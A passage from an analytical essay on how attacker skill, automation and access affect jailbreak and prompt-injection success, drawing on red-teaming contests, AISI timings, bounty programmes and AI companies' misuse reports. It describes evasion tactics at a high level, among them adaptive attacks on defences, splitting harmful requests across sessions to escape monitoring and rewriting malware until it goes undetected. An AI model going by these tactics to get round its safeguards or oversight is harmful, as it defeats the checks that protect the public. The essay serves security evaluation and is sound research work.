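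Across all 2,679 attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 2.5%. That includes the 44 attacks that had already succeeded against it, at least half of which worked again, so the rate for attacks originally aimed at other models was below 2%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government centre that helped analyse the data, also emphasises that attacks transferred mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. There was a similar pattern in the 2025 contest.

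This makes the few successes against the strongest model more important than one would expect from the 0.5% figure. Someone who beats that model has a good chance of beating the others with the same text, and so does anyone they share it with. An attacker whose target is well defended would find help from someone who can beat only the weakest models much less useful.

The exact transfer rates are less certain. All 44 successful attacks on Opus 4.5 came from 13 scenarios, which may have been the easiest for every model. The attacks on weaker models came from a wider range of scenarios, so part of the gap may be due to the scenarios rather than the quality of the attacks. Contestants could also develop an attack on a weak model and then adapt it for Opus 4.5, which the paper acknowledges may have inflated the transfer rates. However, attacks on more robust models transferred better across almost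 the whole range of models, not just for Opus 4.5, so the general pattern is probably real.

### Whether the model rankings are reliable

When a few people make most of the attempts, a model could look weak just because those people chose to attack it. Gray Swan tried to prevent this by hiding the models' names and listing the models in a different order for each contestant. The ranking of models by attack success rate stayed largely the same throughout the contest. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and a model's number of attackers had no clear link to the attack success rate against it.

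This evidence makes it unlikely that the large differences between models arose only from which attackers chose which models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.5, and two equally robust models would show that gap only if the choice of targets were extremely uneven. Smaller differences are less reliable. Nearly all the models had a similar number of attackers, so there was little chance of detecting an effect of that number. The average participant also attacked only about four of the 13 models, so two models could each have had 150 attackers but very different shares of the best ones.

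One would also expect a stable ranking if the same 50 people did most of the attacking throughout. The stability suggests that more attempts by those people wouldn't have changed the order much, but a different group might have produced a different order.

Dziemian (2026), one of the organisers, stresses in the summary *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate. This doesn't necessarily mean that contestants kept finding new weaknesses, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates for the same model and scenario. An attack with one word changed counted as a new success, so a contestant with a reliable method could keep adding to the total without discovering anything new.

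### The larger contest of 2025

The 2025 contest attracted about four times as many people, who made more than six times as many attempts:

| | 2025 contest | Contest published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.5% | 3.2% |
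| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0.5% and 8.5% |

Models may have improved between the contests even though the overall rates were similar. The contests used different models and scenarios, and the later one usually required attackers to hide what they had done. In 2025, contestants broke every model in every scenario, whereas in the later contest nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 scenarios. But the most robust model in 2025, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, faced about 110,000 attempts, roughly nine times as many as Opus 4.5. That many attempts might have broken Opus 4.5 in some of those 24 scenarios.

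*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives an average success rate of 12.7% for the 2025 contest. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* repeated this figure as the share of attacks that succeeded, but the contest's totals give 3.5%. The higher figure may use a narrower denominator, since it is close to the 2026 rate per submission. Comparing 12.7% with the later contest's 3.2% would wrongly suggest that attacks had become only a quarter as likely to succeed.

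The Gray Swan (2025) leaderboard is more informative about the strongest attackers than either average. Five people tied for first place with 924 successes each, counting each combination of model and scenario once. There were 44 scenarios, and 924 is 21 times 44, so they had probably broken every combination that counted. The rules forbade sharing, so each of them apparently did this alone, in a month, against models that resisted about 96.5% of all attempts. For a developer worried about determined and talented individuals, that result is much more useful than the overall success rate of 3.5%.

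The tie also means that the contest was too easy to measure how good the best attackers were. All five reached the maximum of 924 successes, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The ten highest-ranked contestants made up about 0.5% of participants but had 8,955 successes, about 14% of the total. Their share might have been larger if the leaders hadn't run out of targets.

### People who don't enter

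The attackers a developer most needs to know about may have good reasons not to enter these contests. Gray Swan passes successful attacks to the companies whose models were beaten, so a criminal who submitted a valuable method would help get it blocked. The five leaders in 2025 each won about $3,700 to $9,300, which may be less than a thief could make from one working attack on a payment system. A state hacking team would have even less reason to show what it can do. Nobody knows how many such attackers exist or how they compare with the contestants, and attracting more volunteers wouldn't answer either question.

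Contest rules also remove some of a real attacker's advantages. A criminal group can share methods, automate its attacks and work on one target for a year, while contestants in 2025 had to work alone and by hand. CAISI argues that contests are valuable because people adapt their attacks to the target, unlike a fixed set of old attacks. This is a strong reason to run them, but contestants may not adapt as well as a professional team would.

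Contests also don't measure harm. The emails, patients and payments were simulated, and the organisers had already chosen the target and provided a way to reach it. A real attacker would have to find an organisation using a vulnerable agent, get the text in front of it and benefit from what the agent did next. Many contestants who can trick a model might fail at those steps. Others might be good at them, but the contests don't test those skills.

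The mix of contestants is changing too. Kahn reports that in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, attackers beat some open models within minutes, and clever attackers could usually beat even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have since become harder to attack, and setting up attacks on agents takes more technical knowledge. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to mount attacks. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but he thinks it would have shrunk if the company hadn't worked to keep members interested.

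Gray Swan has responded with beginners' challenges and bigger prizes, including $300,000 for a contest in October 2026. It also runs private contests in which vetted people sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards. Those contests can include more sensitive tests, but vetting excludes even more of the people who might misuse a model.

In the company's November 2026 contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It is reasonable to compare the 24 models in that contest with one another, at least when the differences are large, but much riskier to compare GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% with Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the earlier contest, because different people may have taken part.

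## Experts, crowds and automated attackers on the same target

To measure how much an attacker's skill matters, researchers would have to test experts, beginners and automated attackers against the same target. All of them would need the same goals, time and information about the target's defences, and the same judge would have to decide who succeeded. Otherwise an expert might beat a beginner only because she knew how the filters worked, or a program might beat both only because it could try a thousand times. Published comparisons usually keep the target fixed but let at least one of the other conditions vary.

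### Twelve defences that failed

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, is one of the broadest comparisons. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, old attacks worked 2% of the time, while an automated attacker that could revise its attempts succeeded 96% of the time.

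Both of those numbers can be useful. Someone who copies an old attack from a website will probably fail against that defence, and Nasr and colleagues accept that some of the filters they tested would stop unsophisticated attackers. But the 2% is almost no evidence of how well the defence works against anyone who can change an attack after it fails.

Information about the defence also helped. Against a defence called MELON, an automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about how the defence worked, and 95% when it had full details. The target and the program were the same in both cases, so the 19-point difference is a fairly good estimate of how much the information helped that program.

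Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who didn't know which models they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. In 29 scenarios, the contestants and one of the automated attackers faced the same defended model and the same task:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated attacker, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
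| Two other contestants who tried all 29 | below 69% |

Much of the difference between 100% and 69% may come from numbers rather than skill. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, and a few hundred people may have tried each one. The program had only one run per scenario. If its chance had been 69% in every scenario, three independent runs would have raised its score to 97%. The real gain would have been smaller, because some scenarios were probably harder for it than others, but Nasr and colleagues think that extra runs could have helped a lot. (The contest's tables also list success rates of 0.0% for GPT-5 in one challenge, so either a few successes disappeared in rounding or those pairings were not among the 29.)

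They also call the contestants more efficient for needing fewer queries, but this seems to count queries per person. If 300 people send 50 queries each, the group sends 15,000 in total.

The results for individuals are better evidence about skill. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and one of them beat the program, but only by about two scenarios. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. A very good human and a decent program therefore seem to have been about equally effective in 2025, and most contestants were probably less effective than either.

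The contest's average success rates would have been a poor substitute for this comparison. Against one model, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with one, and several other pairings showed the same pattern. The defences are unlikely to have helped attackers that much. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or the same people may have had more practice by the time they attacked the defended one. The scoring rules also rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions that might fail.

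### People who choose to automate

Effort is even harder to separate from skill when people choose their own methods. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In many of its 30 challenges, users try to get a model to reveal a secret. Users solved 69.5% of challenges when they automated at least some of their attempts, and 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

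Mulla and colleagues say that 5.2% of users automated their attacks. The figure matches 347 out of about 6,630 user-challenge pairs, so it is probably a share of pairs, not users. Someone who wrote a program for one challenge and attacked three others by hand would contribute one automated pair and three manual ones. More than half of the 347 automated pairs also included some manual work.

Everyone who tried a given Crucible challenge had the same goal, and the website checked their answers automatically, although it replaced the underlying model in some challenges during the 13-month study. The choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap in success rates between people who worked by hand and people who automated. If those working by hand had faced the same mix of challenges as those who automated, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. Leaving out two challenges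 that nobody solved by hand reduces the gap from 22 percentage points to about 17.

The main problem is that people chose for themselves whether to automate. Someone who writes a program to attack a challenge can code, has decided to keep going and may already have a promising idea, so they might well have beaten the average by hand. Someone who sends two messages and loses interest counts as a manual failure. The study's classification made this worse, because its first step labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated.

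Automated approaches averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Mulla and colleagues call these averages per session, but the automated sessions alone would then contain more attempts than the whole dataset. If they are instead averages per user and challenge, they add up almost exactly to the dataset's total. On that reading, people who automated made 59 times as many attempts per challenge as people who worked by hand, and needed about 680 attempts for each challenge they solved, compared with about 17.

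Automation could still be a good use of an attacker's time, since running a program 680 times may be less work than writing 17 messages. But the 22-point gap reflects both whatever the programs added and the skill and persistence of the people who wrote them. To separate these, Crucible would have to randomly assign users to automate or work by hand, and give them the same number of hours.

### How long experts take

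The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how long its experts need instead of how often they succeed. Its red team attacks each system until it finds a universal jailbreak, and it has found one in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's protections against biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the second's.

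This is a large improvement, but the two times are for different tasks. An expert only had to find and apply an already public weakness to break the first system, while the team had to invent a new attack for the second. A novice who knew where to look might have broken the first almost as quickly, but AISI expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a new attack like the team's. That seems very plausible, but it is only a prediction.

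The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of harm. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put more effort into blocking biological requests, and a single figure for how hard a model is to jailbreak would hide most of this difference.

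The figures from 2026 mostly concern hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. In July, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing so far, often within hours, and expected to find more. The difference between seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 doesn't show that safeguards weakened, because the harms and the systems were different.

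AISI's experts also had information that ordinary attackers lack. When testing GPT-5.6, they could read the conversation monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the filters had classified each message. This access makes sense when the aim is to find and fix weaknesses quickly, but even equally skilled outsiders would probably have needed more hours than AISI's experts recorded.

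An hour of an expert's time can also include a lot of automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a model refused a request and the team then used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts. The hours don't include the time the team had spent building such tools, or what its members had learned from earlier models. A beginner who spent a working day attacking the same system would not be making the same effort.

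### What a bounty without a winner shows

Companies also offer outsiders money for universal jailbreaks. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a programme in which OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. Applicants needed experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity. Everyone attacked the same version of the product with the same questions, so the goals were unusually clear, but participants chose how much time to spend.

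Anthropic ran a bounty programme for Claude Fable 5 that lasted more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, according to a post by XOOMAR on the programmers' website DEV Community. Fable 5 may be harder to break than GPT-5.5, but comparing those hours with AISI's six against GPT-5.5 could exaggerate the difference, because different people were attacking each company's safeguards and AISI had a long record of breaking safeguards.

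Who worked the hours matters more than the total. If participants found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one every 330 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that people as skilled as AISI's team worked 5% of those hours. Their 50 hours would rule out only a rate higher than one every 17 hours. A developer could therefore see no successes in 1,000 hours even if a dedicated expert could be expected to find a universal jailbreak within a few days.

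Companies and attackers can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the examples didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information available elsewhere. That may be correct, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding so, and an outside judge would need domain skill to check it.

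### Matching testers to harms

Choosing a judge is especially difficult when the forbidden activity is also part of legitimate work. Anthropic says Fable 5 should block many things security professionals do every day, such as developing exploits during an authorised test. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 allows some related work, including human-led searches for vulnerabilities. A reply that counts as a successful attack on one company's model might therefore be a permitted answer from the other's, so the two attack success rates would not measure the same thing.

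According to OpenAI, AISI assembled a team with expertise in both biosecurity and AI red-teaming for an earlier test of OpenAI's biological safeguards. Such a team is probably the best stand-in for a well-prepared attacker, but its success doesn't show how far the biologists or the jailbreakers would have got alone. A fair comparison would give a team of biologists, a team of jailbreakers and a mixed team the same target and the same number of hours.

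For some harms, the most relevant expertise comes from having lived through them. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may notice that a model's sensible-sounding advice about meals would encourage a relapse. A former victim of stalking may see that the answers to several harmless-looking questions would together help someone find a person who has moved. A professional jailbreaker could miss both problems while getting the model to say much more shocking things.

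Testers with lived experience are useful mainly because they know what to ask and how to judge the replies, so a test with a fixed list of requests and a fixed judge would remove most of their advantage. A better test would let each group choose its own requests and then have members of both groups rate all the replies. Even then, testers with lived experience often represent the victim rather than the attacker, so they can show that a harm exists, but how often they produce it is poor evidence of how often a stalker would.

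### Forecasting the decline of human attackers

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) asked how attackers would fare as their targets became more capable. They used AI models as both attackers and targets so that they could score both on the same multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro. They removed the safety training from 22 models so that the models would agree to attack, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of the same 50 harmful goals, and the same program judged the results. This is closer to a fair comparison than the contests are, but none of the attackers was human.

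If a model answers a share *s* of the test questions correctly, the log-odds of its score are ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which Panfilov and colleagues write as logit(*s*). They define the capability gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and fit a straight line to the log-odds of a successful attack. The middle estimate across most of the targets was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

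When attacker and target have the same score, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^0.79), or 31%. To make a forecast about people, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the test. Their formula then gives:

| Target's score | Predicted success rate for the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

This forecast depends heavily on the assumed human score. Raising that score to 95% would increase the predicted success rate against the 95% target from 11% to 31%. The forecast also assumes that the relationship holds at scores far above those of the attackers Panfilov and colleagues tested, the best of which scored only about 62%.

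A bigger difficulty is that one score has to represent every human attacker, and a skilled jailbreaker may do badly on a test of academic knowledge. In the experiment, attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences than to those in science and engineering. This fits the idea that persuasion matters but doesn't prove it. Panfilov and colleagues also point out that people learn over time and can apply what they discover on one request to the next, which the simulated attackers didn't do in the same way.

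The results from 2026 support only part of the forecast. Ordinary attackers seem to be succeeding less often, as Gray Swan's chief executive has suggested. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness, and Astra's greater general ability may have contributed little.

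GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, makes it easier to separate the two explanations. In its system card for the GPT-6 models, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol was about as good at hacking tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, but responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests, up from 94.3%. A model can therefore become much better at refusing without becoming much more capable, at least on a company's prepared tests. Those tests don't measure how well it would hold up against an expert who kept adapting.

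AISI's data also count against a simple link between capability and robustness. Using attacks from the large 2025 contest, the institute found that a standard capability score explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues found that capability explained 83%, after they excluded four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores predicted. Their targets ranged from very small models to leading ones, and that wide range makes a relationship easier to see. Among the leading models, where the forecast matters most, differences in safety training may be far more important.

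The best human attackers still succeed. In mid-2026, AISI was still breaking OpenAI's newest models within hours. AISI had inside information and automated tools, so this doesn't cleanly test the forecast, which was about people working without either. But it shows that a forecast can be roughly right about a typical human attacker while the most capable attackers still get through.

### When the attacker is a program

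OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 allows a rough comparison between human experts and large-scale automation. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years. The best jailbreak it found completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and none of them afterwards. AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round. This suggests that OpenAI couldn't have replaced the experts by buying more computing power. It doesn't show that people are better than programs at finding jailbreaks, because the experts had unusual access and probably used automation themselves.

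Human attackers may still have an advantage in originality. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search program produced. Panfilov and colleagues cite several methods that people discovered and that automated attackers don't come up with on their own. These methods work on many models, and once one is known, a program can apply it thousands of times more cheaply than its inventor could.

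Experts are also putting their skill into programs. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developing it took expertise, but someone with a working copy of a similar tool might need little elicitation skill. In the earlier invented example, an expert was 40 times as likely as a novice to succeed per attempt (20% against 0.5%). If both can run a program that succeeds on 10% of attempts, the expert is at most twice as likely to succeed, unless she knows how to get more out of the program. Access to the program and the money to run it would then matter more than most differences in skill.

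Better attack programs also change the risk from models already in use. In Panfilov and colleagues' formula, an attacking model that scores 62% should succeed 9% of the time against a target that scores 80%. If someone releases an open model that also scores 80%, and attackers remove its safety training and use it against the same target, the predicted rate rises to 31%. The developer's old test results would then be badly out of date, even though the target was no weaker and human attackers were no more skilled.

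## What recorded misuse shows about attackers' skill

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on people they have banned for misusing their models. Unlike test volunteers, these people chose their own goals and used whatever other tools they had. But nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison, so to judge what the AI added, readers need to know what each attacker could already do without it. The reports often contain little evidence of that.

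### Lone attackers and students

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal in Britain who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) for $400 to $1,200. The seller relied on Claude for the difficult programming and apparently couldn't have written or fixed those parts alone. The case is unusually good evidence that a beginner gained a new ability, because the seller's requests for help showed what they didn't know. It is weaker evidence of harm, since people can sell software that doesn't work.

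It is harder to establish what the beginner contributed in a case from spring 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) who attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. Working alone, this person used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to run AI agents for a month, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. They also built a service for searching by name for people linked to a political movement.

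Anthropic presents the case as AI turning low-level hacktivists into the equivalent of professional teams. The scale of the operation fits that description, but there is little evidence that the attacker started at a low level. They had a custom tool for finding and testing stolen keys, and a talented programmer with a grudge would fit the facts as well as a beginner. Anthropic reports the attacker's language but does not name them.

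Job titles can also mislead threat modellers, who might easily count a skilled student as a novice. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were computing undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The group set AI agents to search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. AI probably let the students do the work of a much larger team, but they already knew what to look for and how to check the results. Anthropic thinks they were based in Changsha and calls their work espionage, but it doesn't name a government sponsor.

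### Groups with experience

Some attackers have a record from before they used AI, which makes it easier to see what changed. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group already known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one attack, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

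The affiliates' skills were uneven. Anthropic notes that people who attack in this way often don't understand the systems they are breaking into and leave the details to the AI. One affiliate ran a large operation for collecting stolen logins but left their own server address and several passwords exposed.

Russian espionage is the clearest case of AI helping people who were already highly skilled. Anthropic's evidence about one group matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Skilled programmers could already do this, but Anthropic thinks automation might let attackers adapt faster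 than defenders respond.

AI can also supply one skill that an otherwise capable team lacks. A group in northern Yemen that already had expertise in weapons hardware used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group fired a test rocket and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong, so the test seems to have failed.

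Anthropic concludes that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state groups and other attackers. The hacking cases show that lone attackers and state teams can run similar operations, but not that they do similar harm. Anthropic also says people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to profit from them. Expertise could make a large difference to all three.

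### Influence campaigns

The Russian and Iranian propagandists in OpenAI's October 2026 account were already experienced. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The local staff they recruited wrote much of the centre's research themselves and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But they seem to have used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

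The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help with the pitches to editors. They also used it to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI found that campaigns seemed to reach more people when they got stories into established outlets than when they relied on fake accounts. AI made both kinds of work easier, but the operators' ability to persuade editors to publish their articles probably mattered more than how much text they could produce.

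OpenAI saw signs of a link between the Russian campaign and Politology, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but did not firmly attribute the campaign to anyone. It concluded that the other operators were probably in Iran, without naming an organisation.

Anthropic's influence cases suggest that resources can matter more than skill or AI. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone responded. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic reached a real audience by broadcasting propaganda every day on a local radio station that the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's private army, had set up and funded years earlier.

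### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account of the attack. In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a programming tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. They then put another engineer through several rounds of fake job interviews, ending in a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers.

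Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees. He argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the victim's AI was new, and that no other step required a model. Both men have an interest in the answer. Blaming AI draws attention away from Binance's security, while Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, such as fake interviews.

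Segal's argument fits the published facts better, but the attackers could still have used AI to speed up steps that didn't require it. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, quotes Binance's chief executive as saying that the attackers destroyed tools and traces as they went. Investigators may never learn how much the attackers used AI.

The attackers' record also weakens the case that AI was the explanation. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, though North Korea denies it. The FBI had already blamed the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, so a very large theft was within its abilities. The speed of the laundering, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds, isn't good evidence of AI either. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm Elliptic, thought ordinary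 automation under human supervision was more likely than an AI agent.

If Segal is right, a test of how much AI helps hackers write malware or plan break-ins would reveal little about this theft. Binance would have learned more by testing what a skilled intruder could do with its internal tool.

### Two older attacks with biological agents

The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. One studied bird flu with the company's weakest models because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. These cases show that trained people want AI's help with risky research, but not whether skill decides the outcome of an attack.

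Two attacks from before useful AI are a better test of that idea. Besides its trained staff, Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories and probably hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried several times in the early 1990s to cause mass casualties with biological agents and isn't known to have killed anyone that way. Its attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology, but the group was working with bacteria and a bacterial toxin. The group's structure probably also hindered the work, since a secretive group with an all-powerful leader can't easily consult outsiders or admit failure.

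The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence institute, had acted alone in sending them. He had worked on anthrax for about two decades. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a 2011 review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax had come from.

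If the FBI was right about Ivins, one specialist did more harm with a biological agent than a rich organisation with trained staff. He also had a well-equipped laboratory and legitimate access to the bacterium, so skill doesn't fully explain the difference. The two cases are a good reason not to treat "trained scientist" as a single level of skill, though they are too few to establish a rule. Someone with Ivins's experience might also have little need for an AI model, in which case AI companies would have no record of them.

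### What 832 banned accounts show

It takes many cases to show how skill and risk are related in general. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation.

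Guru and colleagues conclude that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. That conclusion may be too strong, because their score partly measures how much the model contributed, and a skilled attacker may need less help while doing more damage. People's skill is also hard to judge from what they do with Claude, especially when Claude does most of the work.

The way accounts came to Anthropic's attention could also have weakened the correlation. If the company mostly notices people who are either obviously skilled or doing something obviously harmful, it will overlook unskilled people who are harmless, so the unskilled people it bans will mostly be harmful. Skill would then look less closely related to harm among banned accounts than it is among all attackers.

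The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more attackers with low or medium skill using Claude during live break-ins. Such use was still uncommon. Only 6.5% of the accounts used Claude to move through a network after getting in, while 69% used it to develop tools such as malware.

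### Which attackers developers catch

Careful attackers are harder to catch. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, while more capable ones make requests that look like ordinary science. The group in Yemen split its work across many sessions so that no single one would reveal the whole project. Skilled attackers don't always escape notice, though. State groups can run large operations for months, which gives a developer more to find, and outside investigators sometimes alert the developer.

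Attackers can also use other models. A platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences also had a model running on an internal network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of attackers who seemed to use several models, and the 2026 report of the same title gives another example. Each company sees only part of such an operation, and a developer may not see someone who does all their work on a downloaded model.

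Companies then choose which cases to publish, which can make skilled attackers look more common than they are. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as its most notable and novel rather than typical misuse. In 2025, it said its investigators looked for sophisticated cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people try to misuse AI and 5% of them are experts. A developer detects 1,000 of them, but only 1% of those detected are experts. It then publishes ten case studies, half of them about experts, because those cases are the most interesting.

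| | Experts | Novices | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Attackers the developer detects | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Attackers in published cases | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The developer has caught 2% of the experts and 10.4% of the novices. If it assumed its detections were representative, it would estimate 100 experts instead of the actual 500. Someone who read only the published cases might think half of all attackers were experts.

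The error matters more when experts do more damage. If each expert caused 50 times as much harm as each novice, experts would account for 72% of the total. Completely stopping the 10% of attackers the developer has caught would then prevent only about 4% of the harm.

To correct for uneven detection, the developer would need to know how much more likely it was to catch a novice than an expert:

experts ÷ novices among all attackers = (experts ÷ novices among those detected) × (novices' detection rate ÷ experts' detection rate)

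If novices were twice as likely as experts to be on the developer's list, experts would make up about 2% of all attackers. If novices were 20 times as likely, experts would make up 17%. The developer can't tell which ratio is right from its own records, because they don't include the attackers it missed.

The developer also can't tell whether the experts it didn't catch hid well or never used its models. If 300 of the 500 experts used only downloaded models, the developer caught 10 of the 200 it had a chance of seeing, or 5%. Better monitoring might catch more of those 200 but none of the other 300.

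Researchers could get a better estimate by taking all the serious breaches that police and security firms investigated in a year and asking AI companies which of the attackers they had already banned. Comparing the answers for skilled and unskilled attackers would show roughly how much harder the skilled ones are to catch. This method would still leave out breaches that no victim noticed, and skilled attackers probably carry out most of those.

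## Risk models that sort attackers into levels

Nobody can count all the people who try to misuse AI, so anyone estimating the risk has to make assumptions about who they are. Many researchers and companies sort attackers into a few levels, from amateurs to state agencies, and ask how much AI would help attackers at each level. This is better than using one average for all attackers, but it works well only if the attackers within a level are similar and stay at that level.

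### RAND's five levels

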